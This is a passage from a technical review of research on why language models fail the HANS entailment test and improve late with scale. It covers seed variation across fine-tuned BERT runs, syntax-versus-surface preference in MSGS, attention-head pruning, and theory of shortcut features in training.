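| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 / 91 | 97 / 57 | 1.9 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 64 | 97 / 58 | 2.2 / 2.1 |
| PaLM | 98 / 60 | 99 / 55 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 94 / 68 | 98 / 51 | 2.0 / 2.1 |

For five of these six models, the change in d′ is within sampling error for 300 pairs per label. The models mostly became more likely to answer "entailment". The exception is GPT-3, which nearly stopped distinguishing the two kinds of pair. Yuan and colleagues usually found instead that reasoning weakened the bias. The examples in the prompt may explain the difference, because these models saw eight MNLI pairs with grammatical descriptions, while Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

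Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that more directly separates the effect of model size from that of training data. After training on MNLI, GPT-3 and the far smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS. This agrees with the plateau Gupta and colleagues found in fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters, and suggests that training on MNLI keeps the distractor strong regardless of model size.

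### Newer models and a public test set

Published HANS scores for models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce, especially for models that reason at length before answering. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Their fine-tuned BERT scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o's HANS score was above the 76% average of McCoy and colleagues' crowdworkers but well below the linguists' 97%.

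GPT-4o's errors still seem to lean toward "entailment". When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model's HANS accuracy rose to 87% but its MNLI accuracy fell to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences and led the model to answer "non-entailment" more often. That change improves HANS accuracy only if the model was giving that answer too rarely before.

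Scores from different studies aren't closely comparable. GPT-4 averages 90% in Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot results and about 80% in Mueller and colleagues' test with MNLI examples, so GPT-4o's 82% doesn't mean newer models do worse. Fine-tuning studies still treat HANS as a weak spot for models. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on MNLI and uses HANS to measure what it calls the model's "blindspot".

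The closest evidence on newer models comes from syllogisms, where the believability of a conclusion can compete with the logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether conclusions follow from their premises. Six scored above 95%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 99.6%, while the weakest scored close to 50%. When the same answers were scored by whether the conclusion was believable, the best models were near chance, as expected if they followed the logic and ignored plausibility. Believability is a different distractor from word overlap, but these results suggest that HANS is probably close to solved for the strongest current models, though no published scores confirm this.

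A near-perfect score would also be hard to interpret. HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen its sentences, or papers explaining the answers, in pretraining. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether they had seen the test data, and the models did not say they had. Google's Bard, which was not part of the study, said it had seen datasets like HANS. Both answers are weak evidence, since models can't reliably report what their training text contained.

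Exposure alone could produce a late rise. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a tenfold increase in model size led to models memorizing roughly 19% more of the training data. Larger models would then do better on a public test without being better at syntax. Memorization can't explain the rise among the BERT models, because Google released BERT in 2018, before HANS existed. It also doesn't fit GPT-4's results in 2023, when its mistakes were concentrated on the subsequence and constituent pairs that contradict the shortcut. Memorizing the answers wouldn't make a model fail on those pairs in particular.

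The best check would be new sentence pairs with structures that HANS doesn't use. Putting new nouns and verbs in the HANS templates wouldn't be enough, because a model can learn the templates without learning the underlying syntax, as McCoy and colleagues' retraining of BERT suggests.

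## Differences between training runs of the same model

Training the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models, because the seed determines some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Most scaling curves show one run, or the average of a few, at each size, so they don't show this variation. A third possible explanation for the late rise on HANS is that some runs learn a syntactic rule while others keep the overlap shortcut, and stronger models just learn the rule in more of their runs.

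### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT base on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs. They differed only in the order of the training pairs and in the initial weights of the small classifier that predicts the label from BERT's output.

The 100 runs performed similarly on MNLI, with accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Every run was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on the same 526.

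On the HANS non-entailment pairs, accuracy varied enormously (figures in percent):

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
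| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The subject-object swaps are among the simplest pairs in HANS, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on them ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs of the same model. The original HANS study reported 0% for BERT on this subcase, but another run could have got two thirds of the pairs right. With 1,000 pairs per subcase, the choice of test pairs accounts for only a percentage point or two of these differences.

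Label bias doesn't explain the spread either. On the lexical overlap pairs, every run got 93% to 98% of the entailment pairs right. The best run on the non-entailment pairs therefore had a d′ of at least 1.6, and the worst had at most 0.4. For comparison, Bandel and colleagues' results imply a d′ of 1.41 for BERT large after six epochs.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (sets of weights that no small change would improve) and that training is equally likely to end in any of them. The starting weights and the order of the examples would then determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, the researchers propose models with a stronger built-in preference for some rules over others and training data that covers more sentence structures.

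### Different pretraining runs

The 100 runs shared their pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were also repeated. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. Most published results on BERT come from a few released artifacts, so they may not hold for the procedure in general.

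Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT base 25 times with different seeds and released all the copies so that researchers could study the training procedure. They fine-tuned each copy five times on each of eight standard language tasks, including MNLI. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them on Quora question pairs.

"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate how uncertain an average score is. It randomly samples both the pretraining runs and the test examples, with replacement, and calculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on the particular runs and examples. On the lexical overlap pairs, nearly all the uncertainty would come from the runs, because the standard deviation between runs is 12 points and the sampling error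 from 5,000 test pairs is less than one point.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports HANS accuracy for 100 versions of BERT large, made by pretraining the model five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times on MNLI. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. HANS accuracy varied widely with both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and MNLI accuracy predicted it poorly. BERT large lies on the rising part of the HANS curve, so runs still vary after the rise begins.

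### Straight lines between models

If good and bad runs end in different minima, something should separate them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for it in McCoy's 100 models. They treated each model's weights as a point θ in a space with one dimension per weight, and moved in a straight line from model A to model B:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

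They built a model at every tenth of the way from A's weights to B's and measured its loss on 512 MNLI pairs. The barrier between A and B is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a straight line between the losses of A and B. If A and B both have a loss of 0.45 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.60 (invented numbers), the barrier is at least 0.15.

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five runs that scored best on the lexical overlap non-entailment pairs with the five that scored worst. Good runs connected well to each other, as did bad runs, but the lines between good and bad runs crossed a barrier. They then measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between every two of the 100 models and used these values to divide the models into two groups.

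| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Non-entailment accuracy, lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the row above | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The method grouped runs using only MNLI loss, so the difference between the groups on HANS was not built in. But the larger group had not learned the syntactic rule, since it got less than a third of these pairs right. Runs in the smaller group tended to do better on the constituent non-entailment pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses heuristics that need some syntax, such as the constituent heuristic, and that the smaller group treats sentences as unordered sets of words. The barrier therefore mostly separates runs that rely on different shortcuts.

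The barrier appears on the straight path between good and bad runs, but curved paths with almost constant MNLI loss also connect them, so the minima aren't completely isolated. Many researchers expect models to generalize better if small changes to their weights barely raise the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured this sensitivity for 50 of the 100 BERTs and found it almost unrelated to HANS accuracy (rank correlation at most 0.04).

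### Clusters of runs at different sizes

The BERT studies show how much runs vary at one model size. Testing whether the share of good runs grows with size requires many runs at several sizes, which is expensive for large models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used small models and partly reset larger ones.

| Task | What the model had to do | Runs per setting |
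|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of length 40 after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 |
| Counting | Write sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions after the researchers reset the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model and trained it further on news and exam questions | Up to 80 |
| Question formation | Turn statements into questions by the correct syntactic rule, after training on examples that also fit a simpler wrong rule | 80 |

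Every run of the smallest models failed at addition. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped at one size, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scale changes the probability that a run lands in the high-accuracy cluster, and that a gradual change in this probability can produce a sudden jump.

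Because they used exact-match accuracy, the clusters could have come from the scoring. They checked this with a continuous error measure:

error = average over all test sequences of the highest loss on any token in the sequence.

The addition runs still formed two clusters when measured by loss, which has no cutoff between right and wrong. The clusters were less distinct on counting. On MMLU, the distribution of loss across runs also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while on ordinary pretraining text it had only one. So although right-or-wrong scoring can exaggerate the distance between good and bad runs, it didn't create the two clusters on these tasks.

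Below a certain size, no run succeeds, so this account still includes a threshold. One-layer models trained to count never generalized to longer sequences, however wide they were. On addition, the better cluster of runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (heads are the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use). Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a plot with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

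Question formation is the closest of the four tasks to HANS, because a simple rule competes with a syntactic one, as in Mueller and colleagues' test with auxiliary verbs. Three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70%. With six layers, most runs reached 100% but some scored 0%. Each larger model followed one rule consistently, and the seed determined which. When 10% of the added practice sentences had a structure that favors the syntactic rule, some runs scored 0% and others scored 80–100%. The average was far higher than when none of the added sentences had that structure.

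When Zhao and colleagues made four-layer models wider, average accuracy fell and then rose again, but the average among successful runs (those above 50%) rose throughout. The dip came from a fall in the share of successful runs. Average accuracy can therefore follow a U-shaped curve without successful models getting worse on average, but this doesn't explain why success became less likely.

Pretrained language models show a similar effect on some simple skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to predict the next 9. Some runs of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million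 parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

In a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that learning the patterns was the bottleneck. The researchers caution that their models are small and their tasks simple.

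Runs of the same model can learn different skills and still score similarly on a benchmark that averages over many skills. *PolyPythias* (2025) introduced ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes and found that language modeling was largely stable across seeds.

### A worked example

Suppose each training run either learns the syntactic rule and gets 90% of the non-entailment pairs right, or keeps the shortcut and gets 10% right. Average accuracy is then 10% plus 80 percentage points times the share of runs that learn the rule, which grows from 5% to 90% over five model sizes. The last two rows show what two researchers might find if each trained one model per size.

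| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good runs | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Average accuracy over many runs | 14% | 26% | 46% | 66% | 82% |
| Most common accuracy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| First researcher's runs | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second researcher's runs | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 12 to 20 points at each step. Both researchers trained the same five models, but the first sees an emergent ability at size 3, while the second sees accuracy rise, collapse and recover. Neither could have observed a run that scored 46%.

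With one run per size, the chance of seeing a single clean jump is 65%. The jump is most likely to appear between sizes 3 and 4 (26%) or sizes 2 and 3 (22%), but it could fall between any two neighboring sizes. The chance that accuracy falls at least once as the models grow is 34%, which a researcher might report as inverse or U-shaped scaling.

A few more runs can still miss one of the two clusters. At size 3, three runs would all land in the same cluster 26% of the time. At size 1, ten runs would all be bad 60% of the time. Estimating the share of good runs at size 3 with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 25 runs.

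Repeated runs can also distinguish this explanation from hidden steady progress, which would produce a similar jump in a plot of single runs. If every run's margin rises steadily and the runs are alike, runs near the threshold should all have similar, intermediate accuracies. If instead the share of good runs changes, an intermediate average should come from a mix of high and low scores.

### Two clusters or a continuum on HANS

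The 100 BERT runs fit neither prediction neatly. Their scores vary far more than steady progress would predict, but they don't cluster at two extremes. If the subject-object swap scores had formed two clusters at 0% and 66%, with the observed mean of 19%, their standard deviation would have been about 30 points. It was 17 points, so many runs must have scored in between. For lexical overlap as a whole, clusters at 5% and 55% would give a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with the observed 12.

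The two groups that Juneja and colleagues found overlap in their HANS scores. The best of the 12 runs in the smaller group scored about 16%. If scores in the larger group follow a normal distribution, about one in ten of its 88 runs would have scored lower than that. Adding two normal curves with the published means and spreads gives a main peak near 30% and a small bump near 10%. The dip between them is only a fifth lower than the bump, which is too shallow for a sample of 100 runs to show reliably.

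Juneja and colleagues note that the link between a run's group and its HANS accuracy is continuous, since runs in the larger group that lie near the boundary behave a little more like runs in the smaller group. They found no clear groups among RoBERTa models, which did better on lexical overlap. The evidence thus favors a continuum of runs at the size of BERT base, perhaps with a small separate group at the bottom.

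This doesn't rule out two clusters at other model sizes. On Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the runs split only at certain sizes and with certain training data, and 100 copies of one model can't show whether smaller or larger models would split. Accuracy could also obscure clusters in BERT, because each subcase may have its own. Measuring the margins would be a more precise test, and anyone can do it because McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 models.

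### What one run per size can establish

One successful run is enough to show that a model of a given size can learn the rule from its training data, but one failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't. If 20% of runs succeed, a researcher who trains the model once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and could wrongly conclude that it is too small.

How large a gap between two models must be to rule out chance depends on which part of HANS is plotted. On lexical overlap non-entailment pairs, two runs of BERT base can easily differ by 30 points. Bandel and colleagues reported medians of six runs, which reduces the noise. If all their models vary as much as BERT base, a gap between two medians needs to be about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 72-point gap between RoBERTa base and RoBERTa large after one epoch and the 25-point gap between BERT base and BERT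 large after six epochs are both larger than that. The 10-point fall from BERT medium to BERT base after one epoch is smaller, so it could be due to chance.

Overall HANS accuracy varies much less between runs than accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailment pairs, because those pairs make up only a sixth of the test. The published spreads for the six parts imply that overall accuracy has a standard deviation of at most about 4 points between runs of BERT base, so two runs would rarely differ by more than 11. Bhargava and colleagues found a gap of 18 points between BERT base and BERT large, and their two training programs gave scores 15 points apart for BERT base. The seed is unlikely to explain either difference. The rise in overall accuracy from BERT base to BERT large is probably real, but a plot with one run per size can't show whether all runs improved together or more of them learned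 a better rule.

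## Knowing syntax and relying on it

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT base from the same pretrained weights, so all the copies started with the same knowledge of syntax. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on subject-object swaps still ranged from 0% to 66%. Some of that difference must come from how the copies learned to use that knowledge during fine-tuning, and the same may be true of the difference between weak and strong models. A stronger model could do better on HANS because pretraining taught it syntax that a weaker model lacks, or both models could know the syntax and only the stronger one use it to judge entailment.

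### Twenty tasks with two possible rules

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test set called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) to separate the two cases. In each of its 20 tasks, a model learns to sort sentences into two classes, and two rules fit every training example. One rule uses a linguistic feature, and the other uses a surface feature that a simple program could check without analyzing grammar.

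| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| Has an irregular past-tense verb | Starts with "the" |
| Has an adjective | Is longer than a set number of words |
| Uses the control construction ("Sue is eager to sleep", but not "Sue is likely to sleep") | Contains "the" |
| Has a main verb in the "-ing" form | Has "the" before "a" |
| | Is in title case |

Each linguistic feature is paired with each surface feature, which gives the 20 tasks. The two rules disagree on the test sentences, so a model's answers show which one it learned. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 if the model always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. A score of −1 means 0% accuracy, the same floor as on the HANS non-entailment pairs.

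Unlike HANS, MSGS has a control task for each of its nine features. Only one rule fits the training data in each control task, so the task tests whether a model can learn the feature at all.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They also repeated each task after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface rule.

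Most models did almost perfectly on the controls. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, on which models with less than 100 million words did poorly. The preference for linguistic rules came much later:

| Words of pretraining text | Preferred rule without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Above 1%, if at all |
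| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic in many cases, surface in others | Little or none needed |

The models could therefore learn most of these features long before they preferred them. Warstadt and colleagues tested no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so their results can't show how sharp the change in preference is. The public model was also trained on news and web text that the other 12 models were not, and none of those 12 was larger than it, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the change.

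The amount of pretraining at which models switched to grammar also depended on the competing surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favored title case. RoBERTa base usually chose the linguistic rule over "contains 'the'", although the presence of that word matched the training labels perfectly.

BERT's pretraining text, at about 3.3 billion tokens, falls in the untested gap, and BERT base is also where the HANS curve starts to bend. MNLI's share of counterexamples is harder to compare with the shares in MSGS. The 261 pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted are 0.07% of the training set, less than the smallest share in MSGS, but 11% of the pairs with complete overlap, more than the largest share. Neither percentage is exactly comparable, because the surface rule applies to every sentence in MSGS but rarely applies in MNLI.

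Entailment is also harder than the MSGS tasks, because it depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data to learn such features and to prefer them. They dropped one candidate feature, whether a sentence contains antonyms, because only RoBERTa base could pass its control task. Models may therefore learn harder features late, as well as rely on them late.

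### How a late preference looks like a late ability

A model that can't parse a sentence and a model that parses it but follows word overlap both score 0% on the HANS non-entailment pairs. The score starts to rise only when the second model changes its preference. Suppose that a model's margin on these pairs is

margin = *w* × *s* − (1 − *w*) × 3,

where *s* is the strength of its syntactic evidence, *w* is the weight it gives to that evidence, and 3 is the strength of the evidence from word overlap. On a control test, where overlap plays no role, the margin is just *s*. The table uses invented values for five successive models and assumes that margins have a standard deviation of 1.

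| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic evidence *s* | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on syntax *w* | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on a syntax control | 69% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on non-entailment pairs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4% | 50% | 96% |

Model 2 has learned nearly all the syntax it needs, but its non-entailment accuracy is only 0.2 points higher than Model 1's. From Model 3 to Model 5, that accuracy rises by 92 points while knowledge of syntax stays the same. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the ability to handle syntax appears at Model 4. The rise would meet Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, because that definition is based on performance and not its cause.

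A good control score in a small model doesn't show when its preference will change. The share of counterexamples it needs in fine-tuning to abandon the surface rule is more informative. In MSGS, this share fell with more pretraining while models fine-tuned without counterexamples still preferred the surface rule. A researcher could therefore have anticipated the change from models that scored near −1.

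### Heads that match words

A model that has learned both rules might store them in separate parts of the network and switch from one part to the other during training. Researchers have explained grokking this way, a phenomenon in which a small network fits its training data quickly but generalizes only after much more training, often abruptly. Tu and colleagues saw a similar delay in fine-tuned BERT, whose accuracy on HANS kept rising long after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

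In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested this explanation by pruning BERT. They removed attention heads from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, choosing the removals that changed its predictions least, and repeated this with 12 random seeds. When they removed half of the components, the remaining networks scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. When they removed 70%, the networks still got 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost every type of non-entailment pair.

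Nine heads appeared in every network, including those that followed the shortcut completely. If the choice of heads had been random, the expected number in common would have been 0.00008. If the two rules had competed in separate parts, the networks that generalized should have used different heads from those that didn't. The same nine heads were already present in the checkpoint saved just before the model's HANS accuracy started to rise.

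Bhaskar and colleagues measured the smallest subnetwork that matched the full model's accuracy to within 3 points. On HANS, this subnetwork grew sharply as accuracy rose, while its size hardly changed on MNLI. The growth on HANS also goes against the competition account, which predicts that a model needs fewer components once it generalizes because it can drop the ones that don't generalize.

Four of the nine heads connect words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, such as "doctor". If these heads supported only the shortcut, removing them should have raised accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent after removing heads from the full model.

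| Removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| A head outside the nine (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| That head and two others of the nine | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing three attention heads lowered accuracy by 3 points on MNLI and by 83 on the swaps. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to match words and then generalizes by adding heads that use the results. This fits the idea that a distractor task can be a step in the intended task. "Shortcut abandonment" is therefore a slightly misleading name in BERT's case, because the word-matching heads remain but their output no longer determines the answer alone.

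Bhaskar and colleagues report that removing the three heads together caused a larger drop than the separate removals combined. That is true for swaps, where the joint drop was 83 points and the separate drops sum to 76, but only barely true for prepositional phrases. For the two clause types, the joint drop was smaller than the sum. The evidence that other heads depend on these three is therefore strongest for the lexical overlap pairs.

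Their BERT is also unusually good. Its accuracy of 86.7% on the swaps is higher than in any of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, and the table covers only the four subcases on which the model did best. They found largely similar results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalize differently.

### A sudden gain in syntax during pretraining

Removing a head from a finished network can do damage even if the network could have learned to do without it, because the remaining parts may have adapted to that head's output. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to such experiments and avoid the problem by intervening during pretraining.

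They pretrained BERT base three times with different seeds and tracked a pattern they call syntactic attention structure, in which particular heads focus on a word's grammatical neighbors, such as a verb's object. They measured the pattern by how well the attention weights recovered the links in a sentence's parse. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

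The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention pattern appeared in a spike at the start of this window, and BLiMP accuracy rose soon afterward. Chen and colleagues date each change by finding the step *t* that maximizes

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

which is the point where the curve *f* bends upward most sharply over a distance Δ. Every curve has such a point, even a smooth one, so the formula can locate a jump but can't show that there is one. The better evidence is that the spike fell in the same brief window in all three runs, and that the changes remained when they used continuous metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't account for them.

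To test whether the pattern matters, they added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalized attention to grammatical neighbors. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbors | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

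Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their result supports a slightly weaker claim, since the penalized model still scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar.

The penalized models also showed an earlier drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy. The attention pattern still appeared if they lifted the penalty before this drop, but it never spiked if they lifted the penalty well after. A strategy learned early can thus block another, at least over the 300,000 steps they analyzed.

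This is good evidence that some syntactic knowledge arrives abruptly, but this abrupt change can't be the late rise on HANS. Chen and colleagues found similar trajectories in the MultiBERTs copies of BERT base, so ordinary BERT base models probably have the attention pattern long before anyone fine-tunes them on MNLI. Yet BERT base scored 3.6% on the lexical overlap non-entailment pairs after one epoch in Bandel and colleagues' tests.

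Skills that combine other skills might come late simply because their components come first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks throughout pretraining. Tasks that combined two or more operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually reached a fixed accuracy threshold after their component tasks. HANS could follow the same pattern, since it requires both matching words and tracking who did what.

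But some of this order comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, because errors compound when a task has several steps. The order was also consistent across models when Liu and colleagues used fixed thresholds, but not when they set the threshold relative to each model's best score.

### When the shortcut keeps its lead

Longer training helped several models in Bandel and colleagues' study, but recent theory gives reasons to doubt that it always will. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a small network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is useful without the other. The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples, called the counterexamples.

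Early in training, the network's reliance on the shortcut and its reliance on the real rule both grow by a constant factor at each step. The shortcut also gets an extra push, larger by a factor of about √*d*, because a single number is much easier to learn than a relation between two numbers, so the network soon relies on the shortcut far more. Once it answers most examples confidently, they produce little of the error that drives learning, and the push toward the real rule shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), where γ is the network's average margin from the shortcut.

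LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, the shortcut still dominates after training that would be enough to learn the real rule on its own. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the counterexamples.

If λ is larger, they have simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a proof. The counterexamples cause large errors as the shortcut strengthens, which stops its growth at a margin of

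γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The real rule then grows at the rate *R* = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. If its initial strength is *s*₀, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of

τ* = ln(√γ* / *s*₀) / *R*,

measured in training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table applies these formulas to three shares of counterexamples and two initial strengths.

| Share of counterexamples λ | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
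| Growth rate *R* | 0.40 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Time to overtake, *s*₀ = 0.01 | 13 | 59 | 404 |
| Time to overtake, *s*₀ = 0.1 | 7 | 34 | 237 |

The real rule takes about five to seven times as long to overtake the shortcut when there are a tenth as many counterexamples. These times are more useful for comparing cases than for predicting a real run. In one simulation with λ at 10%, the real rule stayed suppressed while the shortcut kept growing.

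The calculation gives one possible explanation for a late rise on HANS. If pretraining gives a stronger model a larger *s*₀ and every model trains for the same time, say 300 units, then with λ at 0.1% the stronger model switches rules during training and the weaker one does not. The weaker model might switch if training continued, but that can take longer than anyone would train. The proof shows that training for as long as the real rule alone would need may not be enough, but it covers a limited amount of training, so it doesn't rule out an eventual switch.

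In the simulations, the shortcut remained in the network after the real rule had overtaken it, which matches Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that the word-matching heads remain in BERT. But the simulated networks split into separate groups of units for the two rules, whereas in BERT the two rules shared the same heads. This is probably because the first two numbers in the simulations determine the label without the third, while a syntactic judgment about two sentences needs word matching.

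Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the shortcut to come first, using a standard approximation for very wide networks. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature, and α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut, the condition is

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

When this condition holds, the average margion on counterexamples is negative for some time at the start of training. At α = 99.93%, which corresponds to the 0.07% of MNLI pairs, almost any advantage in strength is enough. At 89%, the share for pairs with complete overlap, the shortcut has to be about 1.3 times as strong. Fazla and Hashemi illustrate the early advantage with bird photographs, where the background is easier to learn than the bird. Neither theory includes pretraining or language, and this one covers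 only the early period, so they explain the floor on HANS better than they explain when a particular model rises above it.

### Unfamiliar sentences

The discussion so far assumes that models fail on HANS because they follow the shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that the failures may partly reflect sentence types that models rarely saw in fine-tuning. HANS contains passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"), which are rare in MNLI.

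They also question whether a model should ignore word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Changing an overlapping word usually changes the label, so overlap is necessary but not sufficient for most entailments. A model that ignored overlap would do worse, much as BERT did without its word-matching heads.

To see how much the test set matters, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MNLI and compared their accuracy on HANS with their accuracy on the MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. The last two columns are calculated from these accuracies.

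| Model | Test pairs | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 | 1.28 | −1.77 |
| | High-overlap MNLI | 96.4 | 82.5 | 2.73 | −0.43 |
| RoBERTa large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 | 3.25 | −1.47 |
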